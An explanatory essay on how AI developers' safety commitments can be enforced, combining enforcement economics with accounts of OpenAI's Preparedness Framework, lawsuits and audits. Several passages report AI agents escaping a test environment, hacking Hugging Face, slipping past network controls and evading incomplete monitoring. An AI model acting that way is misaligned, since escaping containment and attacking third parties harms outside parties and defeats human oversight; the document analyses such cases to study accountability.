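# Enforcing safety commitments against AI developers who control their own implementation

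## Why a safety promise is hard to enforce when the developer carries it out

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about the dangers of those systems. A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test a model, protect it, restrict its use, disclose what went wrong or stop work, whether or not the promise is legally binding. Enforcement means making the developer keep that promise once doing so is against its interests.

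A safety promise is hard to enforce when the developer carries it out itself. Its staff run the tests, its executives read the results, and it stores the records on its own computers. Control of implementation means having this power to keep or neglect a promise, and most of the difficulties below come from it.

### A promise in text and in practice

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a fairly detailed promise in its safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it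 has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be.

That reads like a rule. In use it is a series of judgments, and OpenAI makes nearly all of them.

A developer that carries out its own safety promise can also decide what counts as dangerous. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that mass manipulation and disinformation no longer ranked as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason, which may be a good one, was that persuasion did not meet the company's own definition of severe harm.

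OpenAI also picks the tests. For each automated test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final finding rests on "holistic judgment". It brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair are appointed for one-year terms by the chief executive or someone he designates. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive decides and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions and the board can reverse them, which is a real check, though both depend largely on management for information. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully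 rise.

The Critical clause was first tested in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, it reported a two-week pause in part of its training and a plan to revise the framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to make that revision before any model reached Critical. It restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its own safeguards sufficient (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

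None of this proves bad faith. OpenAI delayed its own work, at what it called great cost, and published test results. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But the framework doesn't say what refusal rate is enough. When it was published, ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, made this complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, saying that with no stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The halt clause has the same weakness. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and only OpenAI could say whether it had by then "specified" a Critical standard.

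The company has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past network controls on September 20. So the promise has some force even though nobody outside the company compels it, but the company can also decide to stop waiting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its November account of these procedures, says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

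### What the agent knows and the principal cannot prove

Economists call a party that relies on someone else to do a task on its behalf the principal, and the party that does the task the agent. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. Here, the agent is the AI developer together with its managers, and the principal is whoever the developer owes its commitment to. (An "AI agent" is something else, a software system that acts on its own.) Problems arise when the two want different things and the agent knows more than the principal.

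Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard the testers tried or whether anyone watched the alerts. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Outsiders learned only afterwards that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

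Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal doesn't. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The state alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

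Disclosure alone does not make a promise enforceable, because a principal that wants to act usually has to convince a third party. A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to an outside judge or regulator, and many facts that insiders know are not verifiable. OpenAI recently published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and proposed the measure as a basis for industry-wide limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing the news site TechCrunch, that the figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot check them.

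Even an evaluator working inside the developer may be unable to publish what it learns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is one of four outside groups that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If neither happens, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest.

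### Cannot comply, or will not

A developer that breaks a promise may have been unable to keep it or may have chosen not to. For a promise to withhold a model, inability is a weaker excuse than it looks. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains such promises as "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, delaying if necessary. A developer that cannot build the protections should then not deploy the model, or even store it. It can always comply by waiting, even if a competitor's progress makes waiting harder.

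Other promises can fail despite honest effort. A test may miss an ability that a cleverer user later draws out. Under OpenAI's framework, any single round of testing counts only as a lower bound on what a model can do. Containment can also fail. The model that got past OpenAI's network controls in September exploited a configuration error, and a company that sincerely tried to find all such errors might still have missed one. It could have guaranteed containment only by not training the model.

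The right enforcement tool depends on whether a developer is unwilling or unable to keep its safety promise. The threat of a fine can persuade an unwilling developer to comply. It does little for a developer that does not know how to comply, except give it a reason to avoid the activity or conceal its failure. That developer needs expertise, time, or an order not to begin. But outsiders cannot directly observe how much effort a developer makes, so the two kinds of developer look much the same to them.

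California's lawsuit against OpenAI is largely about whether the company chose to take a risk or faced a problem that no lab can yet solve. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is in OpenAI's own files.

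### The kinds of commitment

Safety frameworks are the most developed kind of safety promise. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve allow for amendments, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used this power in 2026 to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

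Governments have also gathered pledges from several companies at once. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and information-sharing, and researchers have since scored their performance. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, noted at the time that the pledges did not explain how the results of red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) would affect the decision to release it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish safety frameworks, which would in effect be further promises.

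Safety terms have more legal force when a developer agrees to them with a US state's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. OpenAI needed clearance from California and Delaware to reorganize its business in 2025. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company that requires, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, relaying Politico (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Because the committee is internal, OpenAI still carries out the review itself.

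Laws have begun to give legal force to companies' own safety commitments. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In response, OpenAI published a second document in addition to its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under the California law. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework therefore seems to fall outside the statute.

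### Who can hold the developer to it

An AI developer has several principals, with unequal powers.

A controlling nonprofit or trust is the overseer closest to the work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, and a committee of its board oversees safety decisions. Anthropic has a trust that can elect a majority of its directors. Both bodies are mission guardians, meaning they owe a duty to a public purpose and can overrule or replace the people who answer to investors. They have broad formal authority, the legal right to decide, but may not have the knowledge to use it.

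Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, and those with voting shares can also vote. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, holders of 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance the two, but an investor who wants faster growth has no obvious reason to do so.

Customers can switch to another provider, and they can sue if the developer breaks its contract with them, deceives them or injures them. But a general pledge on a website is usually not part of any contract.

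State attorneys general have the broadest set of tools. They enforce consumer-protection law and supervise charities, which is why California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's reorganization. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued the company and sought to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Yet these officials leave implementation to the developer. When Bonta pressed OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety in 2025, he told The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

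Regulators in the United States have limited power over AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the think tank CSIS, describes how state bills dropped a "kill switch" provision after California's governor vetoed the bill that contained it in 2024. The provision put duties on developers concerning the full shutdown of risky models, which regulators cannot enforce unless they are in law. A federal order of June 2026 gives the government access to models before release only if the developer volunteers it. The federal government can still act forcefully, and that same month it used export controls to cut off non-citizens from two Anthropic models. The European Commission has wider standing powers under the EU's AI Act, including the power to impose fines.

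Most of these promises are made on the public's behalf, but the public has no direct power to enforce them. It can vote, complain and petition. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) release, but the decision was still his.

These principals want different things. Investors want returns and customers want access to the strongest model, while a mission guardian may have to refuse both. A state can also have conflicting interests. California is suing OpenAI, yet the Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A developer with several principals can cite its duty to one to justify disappointing another.

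### What any enforcement tool has to do

An enforcer has to specify the duty, detect a breach, decide on a response, and impose it. A tool that cannot do one of these leaves the developer free to break the promise, even if the tool does the other three well.

A dispute over SB 53 shows how far an outside watchdog can go in enforcing a safety commitment. In its newer framework, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the documents OpenAI published with three releases in 2026, including Astra, and reported that the levels were missing. It could check for a breach from outside because the duty was precise and the documents were public. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays Fortune, OpenAI denies breaking the law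 and had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project cannot decide that the state should act, and it cannot collect the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Much of what developers propose covers how to set and measure limits, but not how to enforce them. OpenAI's plan for shared limits on superhuman AI, published around the start of December 2026, gives some detail on thresholds and how to measure them. InfoCom notes that the plan leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

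A court order to test AI models more safely is harder to enforce than a fine or a director's dismissal, which is complete once the company has paid or the director has left. If a judge gave OpenAI such an order, OpenAI's own engineers would carry it out on OpenAI's computers, and someone would then have to find out whether they had done so.

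## When a threatened penalty is enough to make a developer comply

A penalty can influence a developer before anyone imposes it. If a developer expects to lose more by breaking a safety commitment than it would gain, it has a reason to keep the commitment without anyone supervising its engineers. Whether the threat is large enough depends partly on comparing these expected losses and gains, but a developer that carries out its own commitments can influence some of the quantities being compared.

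### The basic condition

The economist Gary Becker did much to start this line of work with *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treated law enforcement as a set of public choices. The public chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it chooses the severity and form of punishment.

Suppose a developer has promised a month of safety tests before each release and would gain an amount G by skipping them. Some of G is money saved on testing, but most of it probably comes from selling the model a month earlier. If the developer skips the tests, there is a chance p that someone discovers this and punishes it, and the punishment costs it F. On average it comes out ahead by G minus p times F. If it keeps the promise, it gains and loses nothing. So it complies when

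p × F ≥ G

The penalty must therefore be at least the developer's gain (G) divided by the probability of punishment (p). If the developer has a one-in-five chance of being punished, the penalty must be at least five times the gain. Polinsky and Shavell similarly recommend in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts scale up damages for defendants who often escape liability.

At an illustrative p of 20 percent, a $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, deters only gains of up to $200,000. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, a fine of 3 percent of turnover is $1.2 billion, which at the same p deters gains of up to $240 million.

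Turnover of that size is realistic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, $200,000 is about three minutes of revenue, and $240 million is less than three days. A developer could easily gain more than either amount by releasing an important model a few weeks early, even though revenue isn't profit and a company can keep selling its older models while a release is delayed.

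The chance p is the product of the chances that someone discovers the breach, that someone proves it, and that the enforcer decides to act. If those chances are 50, 80 and 50 percent, p is 20 percent. A developer that keeps its own test records has some control over the first two.

Making a developer give up its profits, as California seeks to do in its suit against OpenAI, is a weak deterrent on its own. A developer that the state catches loses only what it gained by breaking its promise, while one that escapes keeps everything. Breaking the promise is therefore profitable on average unless punishment is certain. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, the state would have to add a fine of four times the gain to cancel the expected profit.

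### Counting violations separately

A law that sets a fine per violation leaves open how to count violations, and the total fine depends on that count. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk levels covers three releases and four categories of risk, which a court could count as one violation, three or twelve. The table keeps the 20 percent chance and assumes that an enforcer who finds one violation finds them all.

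| Basis of the fine | Total fine | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| One violation per release | $3 million | $600,000 |
| One violation per release and category | $12 million | $2.4 million |
| 3 percent of a $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million |

Matching the turnover fine would take 1,200 violations at $1 million each. Violations could reach that number if the statute counted each day of a breach or each user exposed to an untested model, but probably not if it counted documents.

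Counting violations separately helps when a single decision with a single gain produces many violations, but not when each violation brings its own gain. If a developer saves $500,000 on each of twelve tests it skips, an expected fine of $200,000 per test is too small to deter it from skipping any of them.

A threatened fine deters more if the discovery of one violation exposes the rest. Suppose a developer commits twelve violations, each with a fine of $1 million and an independent 20 percent chance of coming to light. The chance that at least one comes to light is 93 percent. If investigators who find one always find the other eleven, the expected fine is about $11.2 million instead of $2.4 million. Access to a developer's files after a first violation is found can therefore matter more than the size of the fine for that violation.

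### Larger penalties or better detection

Two recent analyses argue for more detection, although the formula might seem to favor huge fines and few inspectors. A legislature can double a fine by changing a number, but doubling the chance of detection takes inspectors and money.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the condition to India's data protection law. In its example, a company can save 10 crore (100 million) rupees a year by not protecting personal data. If it does so, there is a 15 percent chance that a data breach occurs and the authorities detect and punish it, which would bring a fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. The expected loss of 52.5 crore exceeds the saving, so the company complies, and it would comply at any chance above 2.9 percent. *Data Governance* concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more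 than the fine, which is already large.

That conclusion depends on compliance being cheap. If protection cost 60 crore a year, the same company would break the law if its chance of punishment were 15 percent. An AI developer that has to delay its best model may be closer to this case, and making it comply may require both a larger fine and better detection.

Heavy fines also do more damage when they fall on the innocent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who cheat to get a favorable automated decision and a company that audits them. The company prefers the harshest punishment the rules allow and as little detection as possible, because auditing costs it money. But if the harm of false accusations is included and rises steeply with the punishment, the best penalty for society can be well below the maximum. In one version of the model, the best penalty doesn't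 depend on how much a cheat can gain, so if the gain doubles, the best response is to double the chance of detection and keep the penalty the same.

Honest failure and neglect look alike from outside, so false accusations are a risk, and they weaken the threat. If an honest developer has a 5 percent chance of the same $1.2 billion fine, complying lowers the chance of punishment by only 15 points, from 20 percent to 5. The fine then deters violations worth up to $180 million to the developer, down from $240 million without false accusations.

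*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), a paper on computer networks run by independent operators, divides the gain from breaking a rule by this kind of detection gap. The breach with the highest ratio is the hardest to deter and determines how strong the enforcement has to be. Suppose a developer could gain $1 million by leaving out a report, which outsiders would notice 90 percent of the time, or $100 million by testing a model half-heartedly, which they would notice 5 percent of the time. A fine of $1.2 million would be enough to get the report published, but deterring the half-hearted testing would take a fine of $2 billion.

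### A test in day-care centers

Fines can also have an effect that the formula leaves out. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centers where staff had to stay when parents picked up their children late. The researchers recorded late pickups for four weeks. Six centers then began charging parents 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

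After six day-care centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, lateness rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. There was no such rise in the four centers without a fine. When the six centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt an obligation to the staff and came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

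The study suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. It doesn't show that a billion-dollar penalty would fail, because the fine was very small and was charged to parents, not companies. Some people who run safety tests at an AI developer presumably do so because they think the tests matter. But if the penalty for skipping a test is $1 million, a manager in a hurry can treat the penalty as the price of skipping it.

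### When the harm is larger than the developer's assets

The condition also assumes that the developer can pay. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause, and liability then deters it less. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000 because he cannot lose more than he has. In another of his examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

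In Shavell's model, a company can spend an amount x on care to lower the probability p(x) of an accident. If the accident would cause a loss L, the socially best x minimizes x + p(x)L. A company that cares only about its expected wealth, and whose assets y are smaller than L, in effect minimizes x + p(x)y, so it spends too little on care.

For example, a precaution might cost $1 billion and lower the chance of a $200 billion AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would reduce expected harm by $2 billion, so the developer should take it. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by just $200 million, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion.

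The legal rule can affect whether a developer takes a precaution. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Proper care therefore removes its liability under negligence but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. If the developer in the example had $60 billion, the precaution would cut its expected liability by $600 million under strict liability and $1.2 billion under negligence, so it would take the precaution only under negligence. With $20 billion it would skip the precaution under either rule.

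How far this applies to real AI developers is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought it very implausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt the giant listed companies, but entirely plausible that it would bankrupt many of the startups. Much of what the startups own is software, brand and expertise, which creditors cannot easily sell, and their employees can leave.

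Trout's estimates of Anthropic's annualized revenue (about $2 billion) and value (about $60 billion) are already out of date. By October 2026 the company was preparing to go public at an expected value of more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A $20 billion liability looks more manageable for a company of that size. But OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a developer's market value would probably collapse after such a disaster, just when victims were trying to collect.

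Insurance could fill part of the gap but currently covers little of it. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though the report's sources dispute that figure. Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warned of "potentially significant uninsured losses".

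A government could require developers to buy insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes this on the model of nuclear power. Developers would be liable regardless of fault, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. The cap reduces victims' compensation less than it seems to, because insolvency already limits what they can collect.

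Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer can check whether a plant has installed a valve, but would find it much harder to check how much effort a developer's staff put into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids that problem but shuts out smaller companies, including some that would have been careful.

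The remaining option is to punish the developer for skipping the precaution, without waiting for harm to occur. Suppose the law requires the $1 billion precaution, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing its absence, and the fine is $2.5 billion. The expected fine is $1.25 billion, which is more than the precaution costs, so the developer complies. With $20 billion in assets, it could have paid the fine. The fine can be much smaller than the harm because it doesn't depend on a rare accident. Under a rule that applies only after an accident, 98 of every 100 developers that skipped the precaution would never face a claim.

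This is the main economic argument for safety rules over damages alone when the possible harm is enormous. Shavell's 1986 paper also describes the argument's limits. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, and little is known about this for AI. A developer that follows the rules also pays nothing for the remaining risk, in this case a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion loss, so it may run too many dangerous projects. Criminal penalties could reach executives whose company cannot pay, but Shavell notes that they are costly for society to impose.

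### Threats that are costly to carry out

Punishment often hurts the principal as well as the developer. A government that orders a widely used model offline disrupts the businesses that depend on it. A nonprofit that halts its company's main product reduces the value of its own shares. By the time the principal has to decide whether to punish, the breach has already happened, and punishment can only discourage the next one. A developer that expects the principal to back down will take the threat less seriously.

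If r is the chance that the principal goes through with it, the condition becomes

p × r × F ≥ G

If the regulator has a 20 percent chance of catching a violation (p) and a 10 percent chance of then imposing the penalty (r), the $1.2 billion fine deters gains of up to $24 million. If the regulator were certain to impose the fine after catching a violation, it would deter gains of up to $240 million. A harsher penalty can deter less than a milder one if the regulator is less likely to impose it. For example, a regulator might always impose a $100 million fine on a developer it had caught, but order a shutdown costing the developer $5 billion in only one of a hundred cases. With p still at 20 percent, the fine would deter gains of up to $20 million and the shutdown only $10 million.

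Several principals of AI developers have this problem. California is suing OpenAI, but the state's budget benefits from investment in AI. A government may also rescue a company it considers too important to lose, and the hope of a rescue makes the company less careful, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". Employees can make a sanction harder to impose, too. When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees made what Trout considers a very credible threat to quit.

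A principal can make its threat more believable by choosing penalties small enough that it would be willing to impose them, and by imposing them reliably. It can also hand the decision to someone the penalty would not hurt. Delaying an OpenAI product reduces the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but it does not hurt a state attorney general financially. Enforcers that deal with many companies have another reason to follow through, because the other companies will see whether they do.

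### What the developer stands to lose later

Shavell's model of the judgment-proof company counts only what the company owns today. Trout thinks this leaves out most of what motivates AI developers. He expects that Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. That is an intuition, and Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research. But he is right that a company also cares about its future profits, and the risk of losing them can discipline it without any fine.

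Suppose that a developer's good standing with customers and governments is worth v a year. A dollar next year is worth d today, with d less than 1. All the coming years together are then worth vd + vd² + vd³ and so on, which adds up to v × d/(1−d). If the developer breaks its commitment, it gains G now and runs a risk q that its partners find out and end the relationship for good. It complies when

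G ≤ q × v × d/(1−d)

With v at $1 billion, d at 0.9 and q at 20 percent, the developer's future business is worth $9 billion, and the threat of losing it deters gains of up to $1.8 billion. That is more than seven times the gain the turnover fine deterred at the same chance of detection. That chance may also be higher here, because a customer who suspects a breach can leave without proving anything to a judge.

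The threat weakens quickly as the developer values the future less. If d falls to 0.5, the threat deters only violations that would gain the developer up to $200 million. If d stays at 0.9 but the developer expects the relationship to last just two more years, the limit is $342 million. A known end date weakens the threat further. In the final year, the developer has no future cooperation to lose, so it will break its promise if that pays. Its partners can anticipate this and have less reason to cooperate the year before, so cooperation can break down in that year too, and then in each earlier year.

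One decisive gain has a similar effect. A developer may believe that the first company to build AI more capable than people will dominate the market, or even decide humanity's future, which makes G enormous. It may also expect that, if it wins, it will no longer need its old customers or fear its regulators. If a breach gives it an even chance of winning, the expected punishment falls by half, from $1.8 billion to $900 million in the example.

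Whether AI executives think this way is hard to establish. Trout argues that they do, citing the prices investors were paying and the executives' public statements about the stakes. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue. But executives who need to raise billions have other reasons to make such statements, and a high valuation shows only that investors expect large profits at some point.

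Anthropic's filing is better evidence of a long horizon and a future to protect. The company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, so it will need customers for a long time. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company told investors a serious safety incident could damage its reputation, provoke a public backlash or lead to stricter regulation.

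The same obligations make delay more expensive. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A company in that position gains more by releasing a model on time, so its value for G rises along with the value of its future.

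Anthropic also warned that an incident at any leading AI company could hurt the whole industry's reputation. To the extent that this happens, a careful developer can lose v because of a competitor's mistake, so being careful protects less of v.

### What to measure, and what goes unmeasured

A principal also has to decide what evidence should trigger a penalty. The underlying difficulty is what economists call moral hazard, in which a party takes less care when others bear the losses and cannot see what it does. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) worked out when using imperfect information about an agent's conduct improves a contract that would otherwise depend on results alone. Roughly, evidence is worth using if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result doesn't.

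For catastrophic risks, the outcome is very weak evidence of whether a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. If an observer initially thinks the two are equally likely, a year without a disaster should raise the probability that the developer is careful from 50 percent to 50.3 percent. Now suppose careful developers pass a surprise inspection 90 percent of the time and careless ones pass 50 percent of the time. A single pass should raise the probability to 64 percent. The inspection is therefore far more useful than waiting for an accident, even though it is often wrong.

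*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that even informative evidence may have no value when limited liability keeps the payment from changing. For example, if a disaster has already wiped out a developer's assets, the developer is judgment-proof, and evidence that it was also careless cannot increase the penalty. The same evidence a year earlier could have supported a fine that the developer was able to pay.

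Penalties tied to measurable work can also draw effort away from other work. In a model Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed in 1991, an agent has several tasks, some of which the principal can measure much better than others. If the principal rewards the measurable task strongly, the agent shifts time to it from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. When the neglected task is important enough, the principal can do better by rewarding the measured one weakly or not at all.

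AI developers face the same incentive to favor work that outsiders can check. An outsider can easily check, as the Midas Project did, whether a company has published a risk level for each model. It is much harder to judge whether the testers searched thoroughly for abilities that nobody had thought of. A $10 million fine for each missing document would probably get every document published, but it could make the testing worse if the same people write the documents and run the tests.

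Trout thinks market pressure works in a similar way. Developers have good reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because customers notice. But he argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophic failures, because customers can't easily tell whether they have done it. His evidence is mostly press reports of rushed safety tests, which suggest this but don't show how much research a developer would otherwise have done.

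*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models in which employees have many tasks and firms rely heavily on tools other than money. For example, a firm can limit what an employee may do without permission. Similarly, a principal that can measure only a developer's paperwork might set a moderate fine for missing documents and keep the right to approve a release.

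## Finding out whether a commitment was kept

The 20 percent chance of punishment in the earlier examples was an assumption. The real chance depends on who is checking and how much the developer lets them see.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a principal, in this case the US Congress, to watch its agents, the government departments. In a "police patrol", Congress checks a sample of a department's work for violations on its own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer alarms, although critics had taken the shortage of patrols as a sign that it neglected oversight. Most of what a patrol examines is in order,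 while complaints lead legislators to violations that voters care about, and the people complaining bear much of the cost.

At an AI developer, a patrol would mean an inspector going through test results, training logs and safety decisions. This is likely to catch common failures but miss rare ones. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 evaluations a year and an inspector examines 50 at random. If staff ignored a safety alert in 60 of the 1,000, the inspector has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one case. If they ignored an alert only once, the chance is 5 percent. Both figures assume that the developer hands over a complete list. If it leaves off every evaluation in which staff ignored an alert, the inspector has no chance of finding one and may never know that anything is missing.

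An alarm requires little from the principal until it goes off, but someone outside has to notice the harm and trace it to the developer. When a developer rushes its safety tests, the first outward sign may be the accident the tests were meant to prevent. Alarms do have an advantage when the agent holds the records, because victims often have records of their own.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A principal that lacks inspectors can make the agent hire an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested two versions of this arrangement with industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required a yearly private audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution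 regulator. The regulator could order serious violators to close.

The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old audit system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system so they could compare both sets of audit reports with independent readings.

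Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent readings put the share at 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the audit readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported far more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

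The plants under the new system changed their behavior too, and their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied). The average effect was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and whether their work was re-checked, all at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The auditors also measured something that a second engineer could measure again. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a test on an AI model if the developer has kept the model and grants access to it, but nobody can rerun a manager's judgment that an alert was unimportant.

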